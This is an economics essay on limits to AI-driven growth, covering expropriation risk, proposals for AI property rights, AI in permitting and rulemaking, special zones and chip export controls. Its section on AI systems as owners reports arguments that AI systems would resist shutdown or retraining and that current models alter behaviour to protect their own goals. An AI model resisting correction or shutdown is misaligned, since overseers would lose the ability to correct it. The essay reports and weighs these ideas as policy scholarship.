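Expected taxes reduce investment, though not always by much. The 2017 cut in the main US corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% raised corporate investment by about 11%, according to Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick in *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (2024). The design of a tax matters as much as its rate. If a company can immediately deduct the full cost of a $100 million data centre from other profits taxed at 50%, it saves $50 million in tax and later pays half of the centre's profits in tax. It bears half the cost and keeps half the profit, so its rate of return is the same as without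 the tax.

Outright seizure is more damaging. An investor who wants an expected return of 10%, and sees a 10% chance each year that the government will take everything, needs the project to return 22% if it isn't seized. The effect is greatest on slow investments. At that risk, a chip that earns back its cost in three years has a 73% chance of doing so before it is seized, but a power line that needs thirty years has only a 4% chance. Fear of seizure could hold back the power supply for AI more than the chips.

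The problem of broken promises that Acemoglu and colleagues describe applies here too. Before companies build data centres, a government has a strong incentive to promise low taxes. Once the buildings and power lines exist, they are hard to move, so the government can easily break its promise and tax them more.

Oil-producing countries have faced the same problem with rigs and wells, and their experience suggests that investors can accept a high tax if they can predict it. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, but it lets companies deduct their investments and has kept the system fairly stable. Companies have continued to drill there for decades. Venezuela took majority control of foreign oil projects in 2007, and by 2020 its production had fallen by more than three-quarters, though mismanagement, low prices and American sanctions also contributed.

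Sharing AI's profits widely might make ownership more secure, because people who receive some of them have less reason to support seizing the rest. Alesina and Perotti found in *Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment* (1996) that among 71 countries, the more unequal ones tended to be less politically stable and to invest less, though such comparisons cannot rule out other causes. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and they have defended it fiercely. But people who defend a dividend may still want higher taxes on the companies that fund it.

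Sharing also has to last. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state firms, but many sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled the most valuable companies. Starting in 2004, the government broke up Yukos, the largest oil company, and took most of it, and few Russians objected. A one-time gift of AI shares might end the same way, whereas a continuing dividend would give each new generation of voters a reason to keep the system.

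### AI systems as owners

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that AI systems with human-level abilities should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to have different goals from their owners. An owner would want to shut down or retrain such a system, and the system would try to prevent this, so each side would do best by disabling the other first. Trade would change this because an AI that could earn computing time by helping to cure a disease, and trust a court to enforce the deal, would lose future income by attacking its customers.

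In its argument about growth, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares AI systems under present law to serfs, who had little reason to work hard or invent because their masters took the results. An owner might also keep a brilliant AI from its most valuable work, for example by refusing to let it do research for a competitor. The paper cites a study by Markevich and Zhuravskaya, which found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%.

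Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems would then consume part of what they produce. They argue that even if AI systems consumed half of all output, people would eventually be better off, because faster growth would make total output more than twice what it would otherwise have been. If rights raised growth from 10% to 15% a year, people would break even after about 16 years. If rights raised it only to 11%, breaking even would take about 77 years. If the gain were a one-time 18% increase in output, as in Russia, people would never catch up and would have 59% of what they would otherwise have had. The growth argument therefore works only if rights produce a lasting rise in the growth rate, and the Russian evidence supports only a one-time increase in output.

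The argument also assumes that AI systems, like human inventors, will hold back effort unless someone pays them. If training can produce systems that work hard without pay, the comparison with serfdom is much weaker. Salib and Goldstein reply that no developer can yet reliably control a system's goals, and that current models already change their behaviour to protect goals of their own. Their case is strongest if alignment research, which tries to give AI the goals its developers intend, makes little progress.

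Critics have also asked whether AI systems that can own property would end up owning all of it. One reply, in an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, was that people might keep an advantage in producing some goods, and that sectors which improve slowly tend to take a growing share of spending. That would keep people in work but would not guarantee them much property. Salib and Goldstein would tax large AI fortunes, which would work only if governments could still collect taxes from very capable AI systems.

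Courts would also need to know which AI owns what, which is hard when one system can run as thousands of copies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a company that AI systems run but people own. It would hold property and sign contracts under a digital certificate, so that a court could trace each action to a human owner. This arrangement is much closer to existing law, and it would preserve the incentive to build AI because people would still own the profits. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than either proposal and would give AI systems an inalienable right to the computing power they need and to their own weights (the numbers that training produces).

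Either kind of AI ownership without a human owner would reduce developers' expected earnings. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving developers a share of what their systems earn. A company deciding today whether to spend $10 billion on training would have to guess how large that share will be and whether a later legislature will reduce it. A law that freed existing systems without compensation would expropriate the people who had paid for them.

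## Whether AI can speed up government and legal reform

AI might make governments work much faster, and most of the limits described so far would then matter less. Philippe Aghion, one of the economists behind the bottleneck model of research, sees whether governments will speed up as the open question. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* he says that AI makes ideas easier to find, but he worries that governments, regulators and schools will adapt too slowly to use them.

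### What governments have tried

The FDA launched an AI assistant called Elsa for its staff in June 2025. The agency's commissioner claimed that Elsa had cut some review tasks from two or three days to six minutes (Buntz, 2025, *FDA’s new ‘Elsa’ AI set to expedite clinical protocol reviews*). Some reviewers found it accurate and helpful, but others said it gave wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks a newer version, which works directly on the agency's own data, could change how reviewers find information. Even if the commissioner's figure is right, it describes single tasks. Speeding up ten such tasks in a row would save 20 to 30 working days, about 1% of the ten and a half years that a drug typically spends in trials and review.

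The best-documented trials of AI are in environmental permitting. PermitAI, a set of tools for US federal agencies, searches past reviews, sorts public comments and drafts parts of new reports. Its developer, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports time savings of about 50% in research, 94% in processing comments and up to 15% in drafting in its slides, *PermitAI*. The figures for research and comments come from the laboratory's own tests with agency staff.

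The 15% drafting figure is an estimate by 19 experts who worked on the test described in *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues). In the test, AI agents had to write 102 sections of environmental reports that agencies had already published, using source documents supplied for each section. The agents ran on 2025 models, so current ones would probably save more. But in a real review, many of the sources do not exist until someone has done the fieldwork. OpenAI (2026), which helped to design the test, expects average approval times to fall "from months to weeks".

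AI has also helped a city find obsolete laws quickly, but repealing them has taken much longer. Stanford's RegLab built a tool called STARA that searches statute books, and San Francisco used it to list every report that city law requires. There were nearly 500, including one about newspaper racks that the city no longer has. NVIDIA reports that one research task took STARA 20 minutes and cost 86 cents, against 8 to 13.5 hours and about $3,000 for two people. According to Stanford RegLab (2025), the city attorney then consulted the departments concerned and sponsored a bill to abolish 140 reports and change about a third of the total. Mission Local (2026) reports that in June 2026, ten months after Stanford had described the project, the city's supervisors balked at the 362-page bill and its sponsor proposed postponing the vote to July.

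The US Department of Transportation wants to use AI to write new rules. In January 2026 ProPublica described a plan to draft a rule in 20 minutes with Google's Gemini and have it ready for White House review within 30 days. The department's top lawyer told colleagues, "We want good enough." One employee recalled that at a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but lacked the legal text. The department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it.

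Using AI to draft a rule faster would leave most of the rulemaking schedule unchanged. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, and the public then usually gets about 60 days to comment. Officials can take up to another 90 days to review the final version, and a major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication. Together, these steps can take as much as ten months, not counting the time needed to answer the comments.

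The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan, an AI system that would track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. Officials project that it could speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* says that the government was still developing the system but had already updated 90% of federal legislation. A government that needs little consent from parties or voters can evidently rewrite its laws quickly without AI.

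Nuclear licensing has sped up too, apparently because of better management rather than AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 17 months instead of the scheduled 24, and in its assessment the agency cited better tracking of milestones. In private dispute resolution, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in late 2025 for construction cases that need no hearing, but a human arbitrator checks each award.

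### One environmental review, step by step

None of these trials measured the total time from application to approval. A rough estimate is possible for the US environmental impact statement, the long report that federal agencies must write before approving projects likely to have significant environmental effects, such as major power lines. About 99% of environmental reviews are shorter, but the largest projects often need the full statement.

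The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) covers 1,276 environmental impact statements. They took 54 months on average: 32 from the first notice to the draft, 17 from the draft to the final statement, and 5 from there to the decision. Half took less than three and a half years. The data do not show how officials spent the time within each stage, so the table below divides it by assumption. The table then applies the savings reported for PermitAI and, as a second case, assumes that the paperwork takes no time.

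| Step | Months today | With PermitAI's savings | Paperwork takes no time | Talks and decision take no time either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading earlier studies | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafting and revising | 18 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorting comments | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Field surveys and analysis | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Consulting other agencies, tribes and the applicant, including pauses | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
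| Minimum public waiting periods | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reaching a decision | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 47 | 30 | 14.5 |

On these assumptions, today's tools would shorten the review by about an eighth, and perfect tools would shorten it by nearly half. The savings would be larger if paperwork took up more of the review, but even if everything before the draft took no time, the average review would still last 22 months. To approve projects within weeks, agencies would have to give up most of the fieldwork and consultation or rely on existing data.

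The law requires little of this time. The minimum waiting periods were 45 days after the draft and 30 days after the final statement, about a twentieth of the total. They came from government-wide regulations. The Council finalized the repeal of those regulations in January 2026, according to JD Supra's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*, leaving agencies to follow their own procedures. Fieldwork is harder to shorten because, for example, a survey of nesting birds has to wait for the nesting season.

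Some of the delay in environmental reviews comes after agencies have finished writing. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.8 months between the final statement and the decision, though agencies had to wait only one month. Management and deadlines may matter more than drafting. The median time from first notice to final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, mostly before agencies had AI drafting tools. That saved about 17 months, compared with 7 for PermitAI in the table. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, though 59% of the statements finished in 2024 had taken longer. Agencies could also overlap more of the steps, which is how Operation Warp Speed saved most of its time.

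Hurried reviews may attract more lawsuits after the decision. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face litigation as others, and that longer preparation was associated with more victories in court. Speed may not be the cause, because the Forest Service also approves logging, which people sue over anyway. If speed is the cause, a fifth of projects end up in court today, and a lawsuit adds two years, then raising the share to 28% would add about two months to the average project. That is much less than the 24 months that would be saved if paperwork took no time, but it would cancel more than a quarter of the saving from today's tools.

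### Whether officials could keep up with a faster economy

A fixed yearly number of approvals holds back growth more than long reviews do, so AI could matter most by letting the same officials handle more applications.

If AI did nine-tenths of the work on each application, an agency could handle ten times as many. If applications grew by 30% a year, they would exceed that capacity in under nine years. PermitAI's reported savings would cut the 24 months of paperwork in the table to about 17. If staff hours fell in proportion, the agency could handle 38% more applications, which is about 15 months of growth. The agency's ability to keep up would therefore depend on the tenth of the work that AI didn't do. If a person has to read and sign every approval, the number of people who can do so limits how many applications the agency can approve, as in a licensed profession.

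Governments may also use AI to replace staff rather than to add capacity. ProPublica reports that the Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

### Cheaper bargaining

AI might make some official decisions unnecessary by letting the people affected reach their own agreements. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours would agree on whatever arrangement was worth most to them all, whichever side the law initially favoured. In practice it costs too much to find everyone, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments write rules instead. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, expects personal AI agents to remove most of that cost in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity.

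Suppose that a data centre is worth $60 million to its developer and would cost each of 5,000 nearby households $5,000 in noise and lost views. The households' losses total $25 million, so a deal that shared the remaining $35 million could leave everyone better off. If lawyers charged $10,000 to negotiate with each household, the talks would cost $50 million, which is more than the deal would gain, so nobody would start them. If AI agents negotiated for $1 per household, the deal would become worthwhile.

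One household could still hold out for millions. Krier proposes that the neighbours form a club in which each household privately enters the least it would accept. Software turns the entries into a single offer, and the developer pays every household the same price. Krier thinks each household would then do best to answer honestly, because anyone who exaggerates risks preventing the deal. That is doubtful if every household keeps a veto. The common price has to satisfy the household that minds most, and if that household wants $50,000, the developer must pay $250 million in total. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when every member of a group can refuse, and only they know how much they mind, the chance of agreement tends towards zero as the group grows, even when a deal would be worthwhile. Faster negotiation does not solve this, because people still have a reason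 to hide what they would accept.

Krier also proposes two stronger remedies. People who name very high prices would pay a tax on those prices, and a group that blocked a project would compensate everyone who lost out as a result. But easier bargaining would still need much of the legal reform that it is supposed to replace. A legislature would have to impose both remedies on homeowners who can now object without paying. It would also have to let people trade rights that they cannot sell today. For example, a street's residents cannot agree to exempt a developer from zoning law, however much the developer pays them.

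Ordinary commerce is easier for AI to speed up than government or legal reform. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists about AI agents in digital markets, predicts that these agents will dramatically reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and buying. These savings could come much sooner than reform because no planning board has to approve the deals.

### Reforms that threaten someone's power

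Daron Acemoglu has argued that Coase's reasoning fails in politics, because no court can make a government keep its promises to the losers from a reform. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and James Robinson add that ruling groups block new technology mainly when it threatens their hold on power. They use this to explain why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories in the nineteenth century.

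Suppose a ruling group earns $100 million a year and has a 90% chance of staying in power. A reform would raise its income to $130 million but cut that chance to 60%. The group's expected income would fall from $90 million to $78 million, so it blocks the reform even if everyone else would gain. The group would support the reform only if it raised the group's income by more than half.

A tenfold rise in output might easily make opponents of reform better off. This is the best reason to think explosive growth could overcome resistance that smaller gains did not. But it applies only to groups that expect to keep a share of the gains. A medical board might accept AI doctors if it could supervise them, but a group certain to lose its position would gain nothing from faster growth and would have to rely on promises of compensation.

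Krier accepts that a government can always break an agreement, but suggests that automated audits and public records of agreements would make doing so more politically damaging. An AI auditor could notify voters within minutes that a payment had not arrived, but it could not force the government to pay.

Governments would avoid the problem if they were willing to pay the losers in advance. When New South Wales legalized services like Uber in 2015, Sydney taxi licences had recently sold for around A$400,000. The state at first paid owners A$20,000 a licence, for at most two licences each, and added A$150,000 a licence only about seven years later. Other professions could reasonably conclude that fighting reform is better than waiting for compensation.

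### More comments, more objections

AI helps opponents of a project as well as officials. American agencies must invite public comments on most proposed rules and respond to the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. Writing a good comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) argues that this effort and expense showed officials that the sender had something at stake and probably had something useful to say. Once anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing, agencies may start to discount all comments, and people with real knowledge may stop sending them.

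Agencies were receiving floods of public comments before modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. PermitAI's comment tool handles more than 2,500 comments an hour, so a hundred copies could sort 22 million in under four days. But if opponents used AI to find 500 different and technically sound objections, the agency would still have to answer each one, perhaps with new analysis. AI could also let opponents file more lawsuits for the same money.

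Broughel argues more broadly that agencies lack incentives more than capacity. An official who approves a harmful project takes the blame, while few people notice when a good project arrives three years late. If AI makes analysis easier, that official may ask for more of it. The legal scholar Nick Caputo, whose essay Broughel was answering, replied that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check agencies' decisions directly, which might change the incentives. Both agree that the law would probably have to change as well, and Kapoor and colleagues likewise want institutions to reform themselves instead of waiting for AI to displace them.

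### What slow procedure protects

Some of the delay improves decisions. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write federal rules, almost all said that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Those offices were judging their own work, and the changes did not necessarily improve the rules. Still, a process with no time for comments would lose whatever the commenters knew. Transportation Department staff told ProPublica that mistakes in the rules they write could lead to injuries and deaths.

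Legitimacy is a separate concern. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling accepts that AI can help write rules but calls policy decisions "human terrain". Courts normally presume that an agency followed proper procedure. Dooling argues that this made sense when officials clearly wrote their own rules, but agencies do not disclose which rules AI helped draft, and readers often cannot tell. Someone who would challenge a rule on these grounds may therefore never learn that AI helped draft it.

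This could cause delays as well as reduce trust. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn courts may overturn rules made with AI. An agency that saved a year on drafting and then lost in court would have to start again, while companies waited to learn which rule applied. Governments that are freer to move quickly see a similar risk. According to Pinsent Masons, a white paper on the Emirates' system puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law".

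Agencies could preserve much of the value of consultation in less time. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group that wants closer public oversight of PermitAI, says that a searchable archive of past reviews could help the public as well as officials. A resident with a good AI system could understand a 400-page statement in an evening, which weakens the case for giving everyone 45 days to read it. Neighbours would still need time to meet, argue and decide what they wanted. A government can probably cut more of that time for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as repealing a reporting rule, than for those that are hard to reverse, such as where to build a power line.

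## Whether growth could move to permissive countries and new firms

Slow reform in one country matters less if growth can go ahead in another. A company that cannot get a permit in one jurisdiction can build in another, and a new firm can take customers from an old one that will not change. This is part of why Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth.

### Why a limit on AI might not last

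Erdil and Besiroglu first consider why regulation might work. A model's abilities depend mostly on how much computing power and data its developer used to train it. Training runs above about 10^27 operations need such large data centres that officials could enforce a limit on them for some time. A few large, visible AI failures might also frighten governments into acting.

However, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI that could do most human work might multiply output many times over, giving governments strong reasons to allow it and companies strong reasons to get around any ban. States also compete militarily, so a government that slowed its own AI would have to trust its rivals to do the same. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such cooperation to be imperfect.

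Training is also getting cheaper. By some estimates, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, and hardware costs halve every two and a half years. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between about $6,000 and $350,000 in ten years. The human brain shows that human-level ability needs no more energy or data than one person uses. If training ever needed that little, enforcing a limit on it would be as hard as keeping track of every child born.

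A lasting limit would therefore need decades of worldwide enforcement and increasing surveillance. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but see no good reason to expect a delay long enough to keep growth at its historical rate. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a shorter version of their review, still ranks regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth.

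### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear power regulation. A country that gives up nuclear power pays a little more for electricity, but one that gives up nuclear weapons may be vulnerable to a rival that keeps them. They think the incentives to adopt AI are closer to those for nuclear weapons, and point out that arms control has not stopped more countries from getting them.

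International efforts have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a good deal, but not stopped it. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Five countries had tested them when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them now.

The comparison also fits AI weapons better than AI-driven growth. North Korea's bomb protects its government even though the country trades with almost nobody. An economy can't grow explosively in such isolation, because it has to buy chips and materials and sell what it makes.

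### How the argument has held up since 2023

Governments have acted as if they had much to gain from attracting AI, and several now compete to host data centres. Military rivalry has given the United States a reason to build AI quickly, but also a reason to test new models before release and to keep advanced chips from China.

The prediction about training costs has held up well. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had used less than $6 million of computing, not counting earlier experiments. Knowledge has also spread easily. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, Davidson notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with more computing.

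Explosive growth would take many millions of AI workers running at once, so cheap training is not enough to produce it. A thousand AI workers in a hidden data centre might be dangerous, but they would not noticeably raise world output. To limit growth, regulators would only have to control the largest data centres and the power lines that feed them, whereas stopping dangerous models would mean controlling every developer. Falling training costs therefore weaken limits on dangerous models much more than limits on growth.

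### A zone with 1% of the world economy

A simple example shows how much one permissive place could matter. Suppose that a zone with 1% of world output, roughly the size of Saudi Arabia's economy, grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%:

| Year | Zone's share of world output | World growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 3% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 9% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 25% | 9.7% |
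| 20 | 52% | 17% |
| 25 | 77% | 24% |

World growth passes 10% soon after year 15, and the zone reaches half of world output just before year 20. A zone that started with 10% of world output would reach half in a little over nine years. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would need less than five. On these assumptions, restrictions everywhere else would only delay fast world growth, and the delay would be short if the permissive country was large.

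World growth never quite reaches 30% in this example, because the slower countries always pull the average down a little. If the zone grew by 40% a year, world growth would pass 30% after about 18 years.

### What the zone has to buy and sell

The example assumes that the zone can import whatever it needs and sell whatever it makes. If it spent a quarter of its output on imported chips, machines and materials, and paid for them with exports of equal value, the rest of the world would be spending less than 3% of its income on those exports in year 10. By year 20 it would have to spend 27%.

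Foreign governments would probably protect their own producers before then. If the rest of the world would spend no more than 5% of its income on the zone's exports, the zone would reach that limit in about 13 years, when it produced a sixth of world output. World growth would peak at about 7.5%. It would then fall back to 3%, because the zone could grow no faster than its customers. To keep growing by 30% a year, the zone would have to cut the share of its output spent on imports by about a fifth every year, from 25% to 8% within five years.

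Replacing imports that fast would be hard. Forethought's main example is semiconductors, because making them takes many essential steps in different countries and no country could do them all without a massive short-term loss of productivity. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Growth of 30% a year would make up for this in just over four years, so a country that expected such growth might accept the loss. A small zone would probably lose much more than the United States, since it makes fewer of the things it needs.

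Small size can also slow growth. In the growth model with c = 1.25, where growth speeds up as output rises, a self-contained economy with 1% of world output grows less than a third as fast as the whole world would under the same rules. Even a world that blocked half its investment would grow faster than this small economy. The model overstates the problem, because the zone would start with existing technology and could keep copying from abroad. The result still suggests that permissive rules are worth much less to a small country that others have cut off.

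Land and power could also run short in a small country. If the United Arab Emirates, which uses about 20 gigawatts of electricity on average, increased its use by 30% a year for twenty years, it would need about 3,800 gigawatts. Desert solar farms produce roughly 25 megawatts per square kilometre on average, so supplying all of that with solar would take nearly twice the country's area. Better efficiency, nuclear reactors or imported power would help, but a large country would have much more room.

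### Factories that build factories

Whether any zone could grow by 30% a year depends on how quickly machines could make more machines. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages of this process. In the first, AI directs human manual workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Each worker would do about twice as much, better-run firms would triple that output, and people leaving office jobs would roughly double the manual workforce. In the second stage, robots would take over the physical work, including building robots and factories. In the third, very small machines would do the building.

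They estimate the speed of the second stage from American manufacturing, which produces about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Robots that worked at night and AI that ran the factories better might cut this to a year. Growth of 30% a year requires doubling only every 2.6 years.

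Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, though the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, from what they call a rough research note, assumes robots that can do everything a human body can and a manufacturing sector that makes all of its own inputs, which a small zone's sector would not do.

The first stage could spread quickly without new factories. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct German workers in German factories, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States and combining them with AI would bring very large gains. If so, fast growth would begin in places that already had a lot of industry, and permissive rules would attract less of that growth to places with few factories.

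The Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian governments would have an advantage in industrial expansion, and might win that race after losing the race to build the most capable AI. A government that can clear land and approve power plants without long consultation could build faster. But investors would have less protection if it later decided to seize what they had built.

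### What special zones have achieved

Shenzhen, in southern China, is the best precedent for the fast-growing zone. The government opened a special economic zone there in 1980, with lower taxes and freer rules for foreign investors. According to official figures, the city's output then grew by about 20% a year for four decades. Its population rose from around 300,000 to more than 17 million, so much of this growth came from workers moving in. A zone could add AI workers much faster than Shenzhen added people.

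Shenzhen still produces less than 3% of China's output, because it started from almost nothing and the rest of China was growing by nearly 10% a year. It probably had its greatest effect as an example, since the government later extended many of Shenzhen's rules to other cities. A permissive AI zone might also matter most by showing voters elsewhere the benefits of looser rules.

Most zones do less well. In a 2019 study, Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite images of lights at night to follow 346 zones in 22 countries and found that zones struggled to sustain fast growth.

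A zone's rules also depend on the government that grants them. A Honduran law allowed investors to set up zones with their own regulations and courts, including Próspera on the island of Roatán. The country's congress repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's developer is seeking almost $11 billion in compensation. An investor in a power plant that takes thirty years to pay for itself would have to consider whether the zone's rules could change in that time.

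### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states offer the clearest recent evidence that AI investment can move. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the Emirates. Its first phase is a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. The full campus could run about six million simulated workers, in a country of about eleven million people. This estimate uses Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for 2023 chips and for the computing done by a human brain, and assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and newer chips would raise it.

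Saudi Arabia has similar plans. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a joint venture between the state-backed company Humain and the American firms AMD and Cisco aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts in all. The amounts under contract are much smaller. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes an 84-megawatt expansion, with 50 megawatts for an American customer.

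Both countries attract developers mainly with land, energy and money, so their success is weak evidence about whether light AI regulation draws investment. Their energy supply is also limited. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full Emirati campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

In return for American chips, the Emirati government also had to agree to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States. It will need foreign customers too. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that the head of G42, the company leading the project, sees AI services as a possible export business.

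Concentrating growth in a small territory also makes it easier to interrupt, for example by war. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Officials now plan to spread the campus over several sites and are considering putting some of it underground, according to people who spoke to Reuters. G42 says the work is going ahead as planned. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a big enough head start in AI, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

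### Firms run by AI

New firms might avoid some limits without leaving the country. A new firm has no old procedures to reorganize, and company law already lets it do nearly all of its work with AI. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director, but neither requires a company to have human employees. A company could have one human director and ten thousand AI workers, though the director would still have legal duties and could not safely ignore what the workers did.

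Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a person could set up an American limited liability company, write an agreement that put software in charge, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Critics replied that most states dissolve a company that remains without members. Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that companies controlled by software would be hard to prevent, because states and countries compete to register companies and a founder needs only one of them to agree. In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that lets certain companies choose to be managed by an algorithm.

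Choosing a convenient legal home does not free a firm from the law where it does business. An AI-run clinic in Ohio needs the same licences as any other clinic in Ohio, even if it registers in Wyoming. The European Union's AI Act covers suppliers anywhere in the world if people in the Union use what their systems produce. How much a firm gains by moving therefore depends on what it sells:

| Activity | Could it move? | What would still control it |
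|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | Yes, wherever there are chips and power | Chip exports |
| Software and remote office work | Yes | Customers' laws on data, AI and licensed advice |
| Making goods | Yes, over several years | Tariffs and safety standards |
| Developing drugs | Partly | Approval in each country where patients live |
| Building houses, nursing | No | All local rules |

Producers of goods have the best chance of avoiding a country's restrictions by moving abroad, because an importing country usually inspects the car without checking how many people worked in the factory. But a restrictive country that imported unlimited cars and software would still have to build its own houses and care for its own patients. If productivity in that work never improved, it would limit the country's output just as Dourado's slow sectors would. Growth elsewhere would make the country richer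 without causing explosive growth in its own economy.

### Chips as a point of control

A permissive country would still need AI chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC, based in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The United States uses its position in this supply chain to control what other countries may buy.

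The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Under the rule, exporters in any country need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies whose headquarters or parent companies are in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

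The threshold for "significant" is low, at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, which would draw roughly one megawatt. The planned Emirati campus is about 5,000 times larger. Companies cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked data centres. The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after buying the chips, and those already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand require licences too, unless the buyer is American-owned.

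This is stronger control than Britain's old machinery bans, because the rule still applies to the chips after export. It also weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that enforcement would need ever more surveillance, at least while useful AI runs on chips from a handful of companies. Their claim would be stronger if China learned to make equally good chips in large numbers, as Belgium learned to make textile machinery.

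American policy on chip exports has also been unstable. In January 2025 the government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but four months later it said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling China chips as good as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. In May the bureau tightened its position again by confirming that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A limit would have to survive many such changes to last for decades.

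These chip controls affect which countries can grow fastest with AI. They aren't meant to limit world growth, and the United States lets its own companies buy as many chips as they can afford. Davidson thinks the most likely way for one group of countries to outgrow the rest is for the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, to extend their chip controls. The controls could slow growth everywhere only if the countries that make the chips also agreed to limit themselves.

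### Common rules and the cost of competing without them

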